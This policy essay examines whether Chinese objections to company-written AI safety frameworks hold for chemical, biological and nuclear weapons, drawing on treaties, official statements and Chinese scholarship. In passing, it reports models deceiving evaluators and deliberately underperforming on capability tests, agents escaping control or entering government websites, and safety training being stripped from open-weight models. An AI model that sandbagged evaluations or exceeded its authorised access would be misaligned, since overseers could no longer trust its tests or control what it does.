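# Chinese objections to company-led AI safety frameworks as a basis for governing weapons of mass destruction

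## Weapons treaties, company safety frameworks and who speaks for China

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out which model abilities an AI developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Most of the developers that publish one are American, and nearly all of the frameworks cover AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. Private firms therefore make decisions, model by model, on a subject that states have handled for half a century through treaties and the UN Security Council. Chinese officials and scholars object that no company can settle such matters alone and that states should make the rules, with the United Nations at the centre.

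### How AI could help someone obtain such a weapon

The weapons at issue are usually called CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Making any of them takes more than published science. It also takes materials, equipment and practical skills that people mostly learn in the laboratory. The main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, and advice cannot substitute for either. Know-how matters more for biological weapons, which is probably why most of the work on AI and weapons concerns biology, with chemistry second.

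The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, describes general-purpose AI models as a source of know-how. Models can give detailed instructions, work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and supply some of the tacit knowledge that people used to gain only by practice. They can also operate specialised design software for users who could not work it themselves. According to the survey, some experts think that the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of carrying out the procedures, still hold novices back.

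Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. Its size depends on which other tools are used for comparison, and developers do not agree on that. In the policy texts that the American evaluation group METR collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. Researchers who run uplift studies typically give one group the model and another group only the internet. They cannot ask either group to make a weapon, so participants do harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues point out that a more realistic study could put the researchers in breach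 of national law or the weapons treaties.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold for significant help to people with basic technical training and another for substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A treaty addresses the state directly, but a company sees only an account and a request, and has to guess whether the user is an amateur or a government employee.

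A case that Anthropic made public in September 2026 illustrates how hard it can be for a company to judge whether research is legitimate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reported that the company's systems had refused to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed work aimed at changes in how the virus spreads and evades immunity. The applicant was a foreign military laboratory, according to Barmann (2026) in *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic could not determine whether research of this kind was legitimate, but the company still blocked the work.

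### The weapons treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers and requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material in those other countries against what their governments have declared. Agreed procedures for checking that a state keeps its obligations, such as declarations and inspections, are called verification. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

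Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, 193 states have given up chemical weapons altogether. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories to the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them, including at private chemical plants. These plant inspections are the closest the treaty system comes to an outside check on a company's premises, though the obligation to let the inspectors in rests on the state.

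Of the weapons treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) matters most for AI and has the weakest verification. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, counts 189 member states as of July 2024. They may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no body exists to verify that they comply. Instead, they exchange annual reports on matters such as disease outbreaks, high-containment laboratories and biological defence programmes, and nobody inspects what the reports describe. The ministry says that China has filed one every year since 1989.

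Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, fills a gap left by the three treaties. It deals with terrorists and other non-state groups, and it binds every member of the United Nations, whichever treaties that state has joined. Governments must not help such groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, must pass and enforce laws against attempts to do so, and must control the export of related materials. A Council committee collects reports on what each country has done, but it has no inspectors.

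All four instruments bind states, and reach people and companies mainly through national law. China, for example, amended its criminal law in 2001 to punish the illegal making, trading or release of toxic substances and pathogens. A biosecurity law followed in 2021, and the government keeps a list of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that need an export licence. None of the four instruments mentions artificial intelligence or makes anyone responsible for examining an AI model before its release.

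### The frontier safety framework

Under a safety framework, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model can do a certain thing, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a weapons example. The threat is that a model could stand in for the expert adviser whom a would-be weapon-maker cannot hire. The developer uses that threat to set a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In the primer's example, a model reaches the threshold when its coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

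The developer then has to test whether a model has reached the threshold. An ideal experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or, more often, written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy quiz is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but passing doesn't show that it would be one. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting before they are sure, as some did in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent.

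The protections are called safeguards, meaning any measures that prevent a model's misuse. (Nuclear inspectors use the same word for their own, unrelated checks.) Developers filter a model's inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and guard its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, so the filters and account checks on the company's own service offer little protection.

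The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back or stop developing it. OpenAI's framework has two levels. At "High" the safeguards must be ready before release, and at "Critical" they must also be in place during development. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity rather than weapons. A few weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company was revising the framework. Every framework that METR examined provides for updates. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026.

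That policy also started the practice, in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page on the commitments (2024). Each signatory agreed to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, publish it in a framework, and not develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that threshold, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI, among those without one.

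METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, five covered only biological or chemical ones, and one, from the Canadian firm Cohere, covered none. In February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its list without giving a reason, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In practice, then, company frameworks can mostly be compared with the BWC and the CWC, because they contain little to compare with the NPT.

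The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. Williams and Freund trace laws in California and New York and part of the EU's AI Act back to them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the developers still choose most of what they commit to.

### Three tests for anyone who makes rules

Critics of company rules often raise accountability, legitimacy and universality together, but a rule-making body can do well on one and badly on another. Accountability means that when the rule-maker errs or breaks its own rule, somebody else can find out, demand an answer and impose a penalty. This is clearly difficult when a company writes, judges and rewrites its own rules. Legitimacy means that people who had no part in writing a rule have reason to accept it. Governments usually point to consent, because they signed, or to a mandate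 such as the UN Charter. A firm in San Francisco can offer neither to a farmer in Kenya who would be just as exposed to an epidemic. Universality depends on what share of those able to cause the harm are actually bound by the rule.

State-made rules can fail these tests too. The BWC has the consent of 189 governments and covers most of the world, but no inspector can find out whether a member is cheating. Resolution 1540 covers every UN member, but only the fifteen governments then on the Security Council made it, and several others complained at the time that the Council was legislating for them. California can fine a developer that breaks its published promises, but the state's law has no force in Hangzhou, where the Chinese developer DeepSeek is based. Anthropic concedes some of the argument in its own policy, where it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge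 the safety arguments of all frontier developers and for countries to harmonise their standards.

### Whose words count as Chinese policy

A statement about AI and weapons that reaches foreign readers as "China's view" may come from a minister, a standards committee, a professor or a newspaper, and these sources differ greatly in authority. The Communist Party leadership has the most. The decision of its Third Plenum in July 2024, which set out plans for the next five years, included the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, though the decision did not specify which risks the system would cover.

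The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for the Chinese state on foreign policy. Its position papers, statements at the United Nations and published accounts of the treaties are official government positions. Its arms control department handles China's work under the weapons treaties and also takes part in AI diplomacy. A diplomat's remark at a seminar is weaker evidence of the government's position than a submitted paper, but stronger than anything further down this list.

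The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees TC260, the committee that writes many of the technical standards in these areas. In September 2025 TC260 and the national computer emergency centre issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with contributions from laboratories, universities and firms including Alibaba and Huawei. This is non-binding state guidance for a whole industry, and it has little in common with a company's safety framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect such guidance to become binding standards faster than it would in the United States. TC260 had a draft plan of standards ready four months after version 1.0, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer also judge that the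 framework is written mainly for Chinese officials and developers, which makes it better evidence of official worries than a text written for foreign readers.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. It tests AI models and advises officials, so its papers give a fair idea of what the ministry is considering but do not commit it to anything. CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that appeared in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but it mainly represents China in talks abroad and, unlike them, does not test models. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but say the exact relationship is unclear.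 A CnAISDA statement is best read as something the government tolerates and may well like.

It is harder to tell for whom scholars speak, because the influential ones hold several roles. Chinese leaders often get policy ideas mainly through academics, especially those at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, who leads a security centre there, was once a vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national AI governance committee and has briefed the UN Security Council. What such people write under their own names does not bind the government. But the heads of their institutions are generally party officials, so a published argument shows at least what a well-connected person can say in public, and occasionally what officials will say later.

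Statements in state media also need careful attribution. People's Daily is the party's newspaper, and its unsigned or pseudonymous commentaries can carry official messages, but it also prints signed articles by provincial officials and academics. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid from the same group, is often sharper in tone than the Foreign Ministry, and a quotation from it is not a government position. If it quotes a professor, the view is the professor's, and the quotation shows only that an editor in the state system chose to print it. Independent groups such as Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, speak only for themselves, though they are useful guides to what the other sources have written.

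Do Chinese objections to the accountability, legitimacy and universality of company-led frameworks hold for CBRN weapons? Could rules that states make through treaties and the United Nations address a danger posed by one particular model in time to matter?

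## What Chinese government documents and diplomats say

Chinese officials discuss weapons treaties and AI in different forums. Arms control diplomats speak about the biological and chemical weapons conventions in Geneva, in The Hague and at the UN General Assembly. Leaders, ambassadors and spokespeople speak about AI at conferences in Shanghai, at UN briefings and to reporters in Beijing. The objection to company frameworks depends both on how the government wants states to control the weapons and on what it thinks AI companies can decide on their own. Officials have published views on each subject, but rarely in the same document.

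### Binding rules for the weapons

A verification mechanism is "the most effective means for ensuring compliance" with the BWC, according to China's disarmament ambassador. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, was speaking in October 2025 to the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates arms control. He encouraged the treaty's working group to agree on concrete measures, "including possible legally binding ones", and to lay the ground for new multilateral negotiations. (The last attempt to negotiate a verification protocol collapsed in 2001.)

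Shen Jian raised AI once in the speech, under chemical weapons. He supported work on the challenges that AI and other new technologies pose in that field, and mentioned a workshop on AI that China and the OPCW had held in Shanghai in June. On biology, he warned about the misuse of biotechnology without connecting it to AI. His remedy was for scientists and others to draw on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary set of principles for codes of conduct that Chinese and American universities and a network of science academies completed in 2021. He wanted these guidelines alongside a verified treaty, and nothing in the speech suggests that he would accept them as a replacement. Still, since China promotes a voluntary code for biologists, it can hardly object in principle to self-regulation by the people who do the dangerous work.

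Three weeks later, at a workshop in Guangzhou on implementing the BWC in Southeast Asia, a Foreign Ministry speaker was firmer about the treaty and did connect AI with biology. *Remarks at the Opening Ceremony of the Second Regional Workshop* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists the convergence of AI with biotechnology among the advances that bring benefits and new security risks, and calls on states to conclude a legally binding protocol with effective verification. The speaker also admitted that the development of norms was "significantly lagging behind" the technology, which is much the same criticism that defenders of company frameworks make of treaties. The ministry proposes to address slow rule-making with another treaty instrument, but the speaker did not say how negotiators would keep up with new models released every few months.

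The Guangzhou speech also contains the clearest statement about who should make rules in biology. The speaker said that all countries should take part as equals when governments negotiate new documents and set up new mechanisms, with particular attention to the poorer countries of the Global South. Taken literally, that would rule out a threshold for biological assistance that a few company employees in San Francisco had chosen. But the speaker was complaining about governments that leave international organisations, cut supply chains and abuse sanctions, and did not mention companies.

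On 27 November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that the white paper describes risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The white paper appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight that combination. Its sections on biological and nuclear weapons do not mention risks from AI. The newsletter suggests that the drafters may have wanted to draw attention to China's workshop with the OPCW, since government bodies have raised biological and nuclear risks from AI elsewhere. The Guangzhou speech, given nine days earlier, fits that explanation, so the omission is poor evidence that Beijing thinks the biological risk is small. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and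 biology.

Much of the white paper's discussion of AI concerns military use. It calls for human control over weapon systems, reliable military applications and restraint in an AI arms race. These passages deal with weapons that governments own and operate, and a company's framework has no bearing on whether a state keeps a human in charge of its missiles. Quoting them as if they were about a chatbot that coaches a terrorist would be misleading.

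The most recent of the weapons statements again concerns chemistry. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Shen (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026 that AI had brought risks and challenges to chemical arms control and non-proliferation. (The written version has these risks "must be ignored", evidently missing a "not".) He wanted the OPCW to keep discussing AI with all members taking part, and announced a second workshop, in Hangzhou, following one that had drawn nearly forty participants from 28 countries. The programme is modest for a risk that the government calls prominent, and it includes no request to AI developers. That may only reflect the audience, because the OPCW's members are states and its diplomats discuss what states should do.

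Shen Bo also told the council that China had received more than 540 OPCW inspections of its chemical industry and had no outstanding issues. Neither ambassador compared this record with AI developers' self-testing, though it would be a natural comparison for a Chinese diplomat to make. A developer that tests its own model and publishes its own verdict offers outsiders very little next to such inspections.

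Beijing supports outside checks that states have agreed to in advance, but resists findings of guilt made without such agreement. Both ambassadors objected to some of the OPCW's work on attribution, or identifying who carried out a chemical attack. In Shen Bo's view, the team that does this work exceeds its mandate under the treaty, and China opposes making the arrangement permanent. That position may have good legal grounds, but accountability includes being able to demand an answer from whoever broke the rule. This raises the question of how a treaty regime on these terms would deal with a government that had used AI to build a weapon and denied it.

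In all three speeches, China also insists on every country's right to use biology and chemistry for peaceful purposes, which is protected by Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC. Shen Bo urged certain states to stop restricting peaceful chemistry. This right could support a serious argument against company control of AI, because a filter that blocks questions about virology also blocks them for vaccine researchers, and a researcher in Nairobi or Wuhan has no treaty body to appeal to. None of the speakers made that argument. They objected to sanctions and restrictions that governments impose.

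### The UN as main channel for AI

The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the meeting that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles. He told leading technology companies to establish who is responsible for what, set up accountability mechanisms, and avoid developing technologies that could have serious negative consequences, but he did not tell them to leave the subject to states. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was blunter about private firms, telling the Council that the world could not leave the development of AI solely to them.

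In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the starting point for later Chinese documents on AI. The government called for testing based on levels of risk and asked developers to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It also called for joint action to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI. That clause comes close to the subject of weapons of mass destruction, but it mentions only the people who might misuse AI, not the weapons. The government supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international institution for AI. It also opposed exclusive groups, an objection obviously aimed at groups of governments such as the G7, which was then writing a code of conduct for AI developers.

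The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also proposed WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation. The plan describes the UN as the main channel in a passage on carrying out the digital agreement that UN members adopted in 2024. Its safety provisions cover risk assessment, testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, and they refer to misuse in general terms. The plan also invites AI companies from different countries to exchange experience, which implies that firms would have some part in governance.

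In 2026 China's leaders warned about the dangers of AI in stronger terms. Premier Li Qiang said in June that humanity could lose control of AI if governments put off regulation, according to the summary in the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). At the Shanghai conference in July, Xi urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global governance framework based on consensus. He also said countries need laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use.

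Those quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI gathered the statements as evidence that China would be willing to negotiate, and they are good evidence of that. They are less helpful on what Chinese leaders think of corporate safety policies, which MIRI had no particular reason to include in a memo with this purpose. Xi's list does describe work that governments do, but he names no type of weapon or company in the lines MIRI quotes.

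Fu Cong, Zhang's successor at the UN, came closer to addressing the role of companies on 31 July 2026. Briefing representatives of more than seventy countries and international organisations on the Shanghai conference, he said that China regards the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI worldwide. Asked about regulation, he said that too much of it stifles innovation, then warned that giving companies free rein could expose societies to the dangers inherent in AI (China Daily, 2026). His remarks support regulating companies, but only mildly, since he warned against overregulation first, and most Western governments would agree with both points.

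The strongest support for the idea that China objects to company-led rules is a reply by Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun at a press briefing on 15 September 2026. A reporter had asked about recent calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down, and about how China assesses the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo replied that no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions alone, that all countries should therefore build a governance framework together on a broad consensus, and that China supports the UN as the main channel.

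This remark supports only limited conclusions, because the reporter had asked about a proposal from company executives to slow the whole industry, not about biological weapons or the policies in which developers set their thresholds. Guo's reply amounts to saying that the executives should not make that decision alone. A week later, a reporter asked him about AI governance and possible talks on it between the Chinese and American leaders. According to China Daily's *China calls for open, inclusive AI development for good* (2026), he answered that China had repeatedly stated its position. He did not return to the point about enterprises.

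The phrase "main channel" leaves room for other channels. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article on the 2025 version of China's national safety guidance, that text called for global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS. Fu described WAICO as a complement to the UN. The phrase mainly excludes a small group of governments deciding for everyone else. Companies are in a different position, because only states can join the UN. This does not mean that developers should stop writing rules for themselves, and neither Fu nor Guo, as reported, said that they should or named a UN body that would examine a model before its release.

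### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The sharpest official criticism of companies' safety work is in a technical document. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, the day before Guo's remark. The internet regulator guided the drafting. Its data and technology centre took part, along with other institutes and companies, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like earlier versions, the framework is guidance for China's industry. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can measure a firm against it like a ruler, even though the firm has no legal duty to follow it.

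TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticizes the safety mechanisms of closed models early in its list of risks, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. It says that vendors design these mechanisms centrally and on their own. It adds that the rules are opaque, that outsiders can hardly audit or verify them, that users cannot adjust them, and that the mechanisms are poor at telling one situation from another. It then says that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that there is no way to send out an update that repairs every copy.

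The complaints about opacity and auditing are almost purely objections about accountability, and they apply well to weapons. If a company announces that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with a pathogen, a health ministry in another country cannot check the claim. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, since a published list of what a filter catches would show people how to get round it. That is a reason to keep inspections confidential, as the OPCW already does at chemical plants, but a weak reason to forgo them.

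The other two shortcomings apply less well to weapons. A filter against nerve agents has to stay on whatever the user wants, so the lack of adjustment is a strength here. Poor judgement of context is a real problem in biology, though, as Anthropic found with the chikungunya proposal. A government official reading the same text might not have known whether the research was legitimate either, but could have asked the other government.

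The passage covers only safeguards, which are one component of a frontier safety framework. It does not cover where a company sets its capability thresholds or how it decides to release a model. One can reasonably extend the criticism to these decisions, because outsiders who cannot audit a filter are even less able to audit the company's judgement that the filter is good enough. TC260 did not make this argument itself.

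The sentence about safeguards that anyone can remove applies to China's own industry as well as to American firms, because leading Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights. Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in the 2025 version. For weapons, removable safeguards may well be a more serious problem than a faulty filter on a closed model, since the vendor can fix the filter overnight but a dangerous open model stays on people's hard drives.

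The drafters also note that some models deceive their evaluators and hide what they can do. A boxed text adds industry reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse. This would undermine any framework based on capability thresholds, because a model that conceals its knowledge of toxins will appear to be below the threshold. It would undermine government tests in the same way, so moving the decision from a company to a state does not solve the problem.

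Version 2.0, which TC260 issued in September 2025 and used as the basis for the new version, has the clearest wording on weapons of mass destruction. It lists as a risk the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China Daily reported at the time that the drafters were concerned that training data may contain basic knowledge about such weapons and that some systems can also look up further documents. Extremists or terrorists could use this to learn how to make a weapon, and even to design and produce one, "undermining existing control regimes". A Chinese government body is therefore connecting AI models with the treaty system, but it describes a danger that comes from the models, and the passage as quoted does not blame companies for writing their own rules.

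The preface and principles of version 3.0 focus on automated cyberattacks, AI systems that improve themselves, and agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) that escape control. Neither mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though their commitment to study "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI could cover them. The Chinese wording does not specify who has to agree. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was more specific, listing companies alongside governments, international organisations, research institutes, civil groups and individuals as parties to the consensus it sought.

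The principle on international cooperation in version 3.0 calls for the early creation of a global governance framework with broad consensus, and WAICO is the only body it names for the purpose. A day later, Guo referred to the UN as the main channel. The two positions are compatible if WAICO is a complement to the UN, as Fu says, but the principles alone do not show that the UN comes first. The last principle repeats Xi's July list almost item for item (laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response), so his words reached a technical committee's guidance within two months. There is no sign yet that Chinese leaders or diplomats have taken up TC260's complaint about vendors. Guo cited the new framework at his briefing, but for its classification of risks and its recommended countermeasures.

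*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report from 央广网, shows more clearly how the drafting bodies want companies and regulators to divide the work. The government supervises and companies carry the main responsibility, supplemented by industry self-discipline, public scrutiny and international cooperation. Li Yangchun, of one of the institutes that helped write the framework, described three layers of assessment: a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator re-examines it and carries out spot checks. Domestic rules determine what Chinese developers must do in practice, but this approach does not treat company self-assessment as sufficient on its own.

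The same broadcast cites experts as saying that AI risks cross regions and industries and that no single party can easily cope alone, which is very close to Guo's sentence. The programme is about getting Chinese companies to take their responsibilities seriously, so viewers would be unlikely to hear the remark as an attack on companies.

### An objection that has to be assembled

None of these passages rejects company safety frameworks as a basis for governing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The objection must be inferred from statements that different officials made for different purposes. Diplomats want a verified, legally binding protocol for biological weapons, TC260 finds vendors' safety mechanisms hard to audit, and the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson thinks that no enterprise can solve the problem on its own. Anyone who holds all three views should also conclude that a developer's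 threshold for help with a pathogen cannot be the final standard.

The official texts do not support the stronger versions of the objection, which hold that company frameworks cannot even be a starting point. Guo said that no single country or enterprise could manage alone. This no more rules out a role for company frameworks in AI governance than it rules out one for Chinese law. Li's three layers also suggest that company frameworks have a place.

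The three objections also have unequal support. The accountability objection comes closest to an explicit official statement, because of TC260. The universality objection follows fairly directly from the repeated demand that all countries take part. The legitimacy objection has the least support as a complaint about companies, because officials often discuss who has the right to make rules for the world but direct those remarks at Washington and its allies. No Chinese official says in these statements that Anthropic or OpenAI lacks the authority to decide what counts as a dangerous biology question.

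China has endorsed roughly the premise of a frontier safety framework. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories expressed particular concern about risks in biotechnology and affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have an especially strong responsibility for making them safe, including by testing them. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, China did not sign the ministers' statement, in which governments discussed thresholds for AI that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons. China might have been objecting to the company-led approach, but its reason might equally have been the host, the wording or relations with Washington.

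The two lines may have stayed separate for several reasons. Treaty meetings have fixed agendas that do not include AI companies. TC260 writes for Chinese developers and has no mandate to negotiate on weapons. The Chinese government may also be reluctant to argue that developers' safeguards are too weak for biology in a forum that could act on it, because China's own industry gives away powerful models. This last reason is speculation, but the arms control department takes part in both kinds of diplomacy, which makes it harder to explain the separation by bureaucracy alone.

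The argument does appear in one report from just outside the government, published in November 2025 by an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge jointly led the report. According to AI Safety in China, the experts observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of the most advanced models, and proposed a UN-centred system with joint restrictions on AI in sensitive CBRN fields and a procedure for halting a model's deployment in an emergency. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

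## The arguments of Chinese scholars and commentators

Chinese scholars have less reason than diplomats to discuss weapons treaties and AI companies separately, and a few write about company safety policies by name. Their arguments vary widely in how much they concern weapons. One is about biological terrorism, and several are about who may make rules for AI in general. The one foreign readers are most likely to have seen, the reaction to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive in September 2026, is about how fast AI should advance.

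### Companies without a mandate

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has written an unusually detailed criticism of company self-governance. *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (Zhou, 2024) examines how developers of large general-purpose models manage their own products' risks. One of its examples is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Zhou describes as a way to track catastrophic risks, including CBRN threats, on a scorecard that the company keeps up to date.

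Zhou objects that a developer is a private body that no law has authorised to govern anyone. Its own managers, lawyers and engineers write and carry out the rules, which is quick but leaves the public poorly represented. Companies do invite outside experts and set up oversight boards, but Zhou thinks these may lack the power or resources to change a decision. He concludes that people inside and outside the company may not accept its rules, or may ignore them, so that the rules fail to control the risk.

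For weapons, that last step is the weakest. A filter that refuses questions about nerve agents works just as well on people who reject the company's authority, whereas a rule about political bias may need users' acceptance because they have to live with the company's judgement. OpenAI's lack of a mandate matters more outside the company, since other developers have no duty to copy its threshold and a government that thinks the threshold too high has no procedure for getting it lowered.

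Consent is also only one reason to accept a rule; another is that the rule produces good results. A state that never agreed to a company's threshold could still have grounds to accept it if the threshold really kept terrorists from getting dangerous help. The BWC, by contrast, has wide consent but no way to verify its results. But a company that appeals to results has to let somebody check them, so weak accountability damages its claim to legitimacy too.

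Zhou argues that self-interest leads companies to work hard on risks that threaten their income or reputation, such as illegal content and privacy leaks, and to neglect subtle problems that are expensive to fix and anger few customers. He does not apply this argument to weapons, where it could imply either care or neglect. A developer would have reason to take weapons very seriously, because proof that its model had helped to cause an epidemic could ruin it. But such an event is rare, and investigators might never establish the model's part in it. A company with a rival close behind could be tempted to discount the danger.

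He also doubts whether anyone can be held responsible afterwards, because many parties train, adapt and deploy a model, the laws of different countries conflict, and injured people have few remedies. Outside audits may not solve this. Auditors who don't understand how a model behaves in a particular setting may turn the audit into a formality that only adds cost, and a UN inspector would face the same difficulty.

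Zhou still sees value in company measures. He writes that developers see the dangers of their products first, respond faster than regulators, and can correct a fault at the source before it reaches everyone who builds on the model. He wants the state to turn their voluntary norms into legal duties and technical standards, with regulators to enforce them and clear rules on liability. He also judged in 2024 that China's developers lagged behind the measures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already put in place.

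The accountability objection reached the state press in September 2026 with Li Yang's China Daily column *Silicon Valley risks spurring AI on with no rein in sight*. Li argues that investors reward scale and speed, while safety work costs money and delays releases, so a company's assurances about its own products deserve little trust. Li also cites reports of delayed notifications and of experiments that escaped controlled environments. The column concludes that Silicon Valley "should not be allowed to write the safety regulations alone" and that governments should require independent evaluations of the most advanced models, prompt disclosure of serious incidents, and liability for negligent deployment.

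Li was responding to OpenAI agents that had got into US government websites, but the reasoning applies almost as well to weapons. A developer's statement that its model gives no meaningful help with a pathogen is the kind of claim Li wants regulators to be able to test. Li mostly proposes national laws, though, and calls international cooperation essential but does not mention the UN in the column.

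Li's other example complicates the case for putting states in charge, because the government wanted fewer limits than the company did. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model. Li recognises the tension and warns that removing a company's restrictions can expose society to serious risks. Anyone who wants to transfer decisions about dangerous capabilities to governments has to consider that some governments may want those capabilities themselves.

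### A gap in the law on biology

Xiao Xi, who heads the school of international and public affairs at Jilin University, wrote a long essay on biosafety that AI Safety in China has summarised. She argues that AI models, especially those fine-tuned to remove their safety training, make terrorism easier by lowering the technical barriers to obtaining and reconstructing dangerous biological materials. In her view, the law has not kept up, since international documents on AI consist mainly of non-binding principles, no specialised treaty exists, and the BWC has no binding means of verification. Xiao therefore wants stronger multilateral cooperation, above all through the UN.

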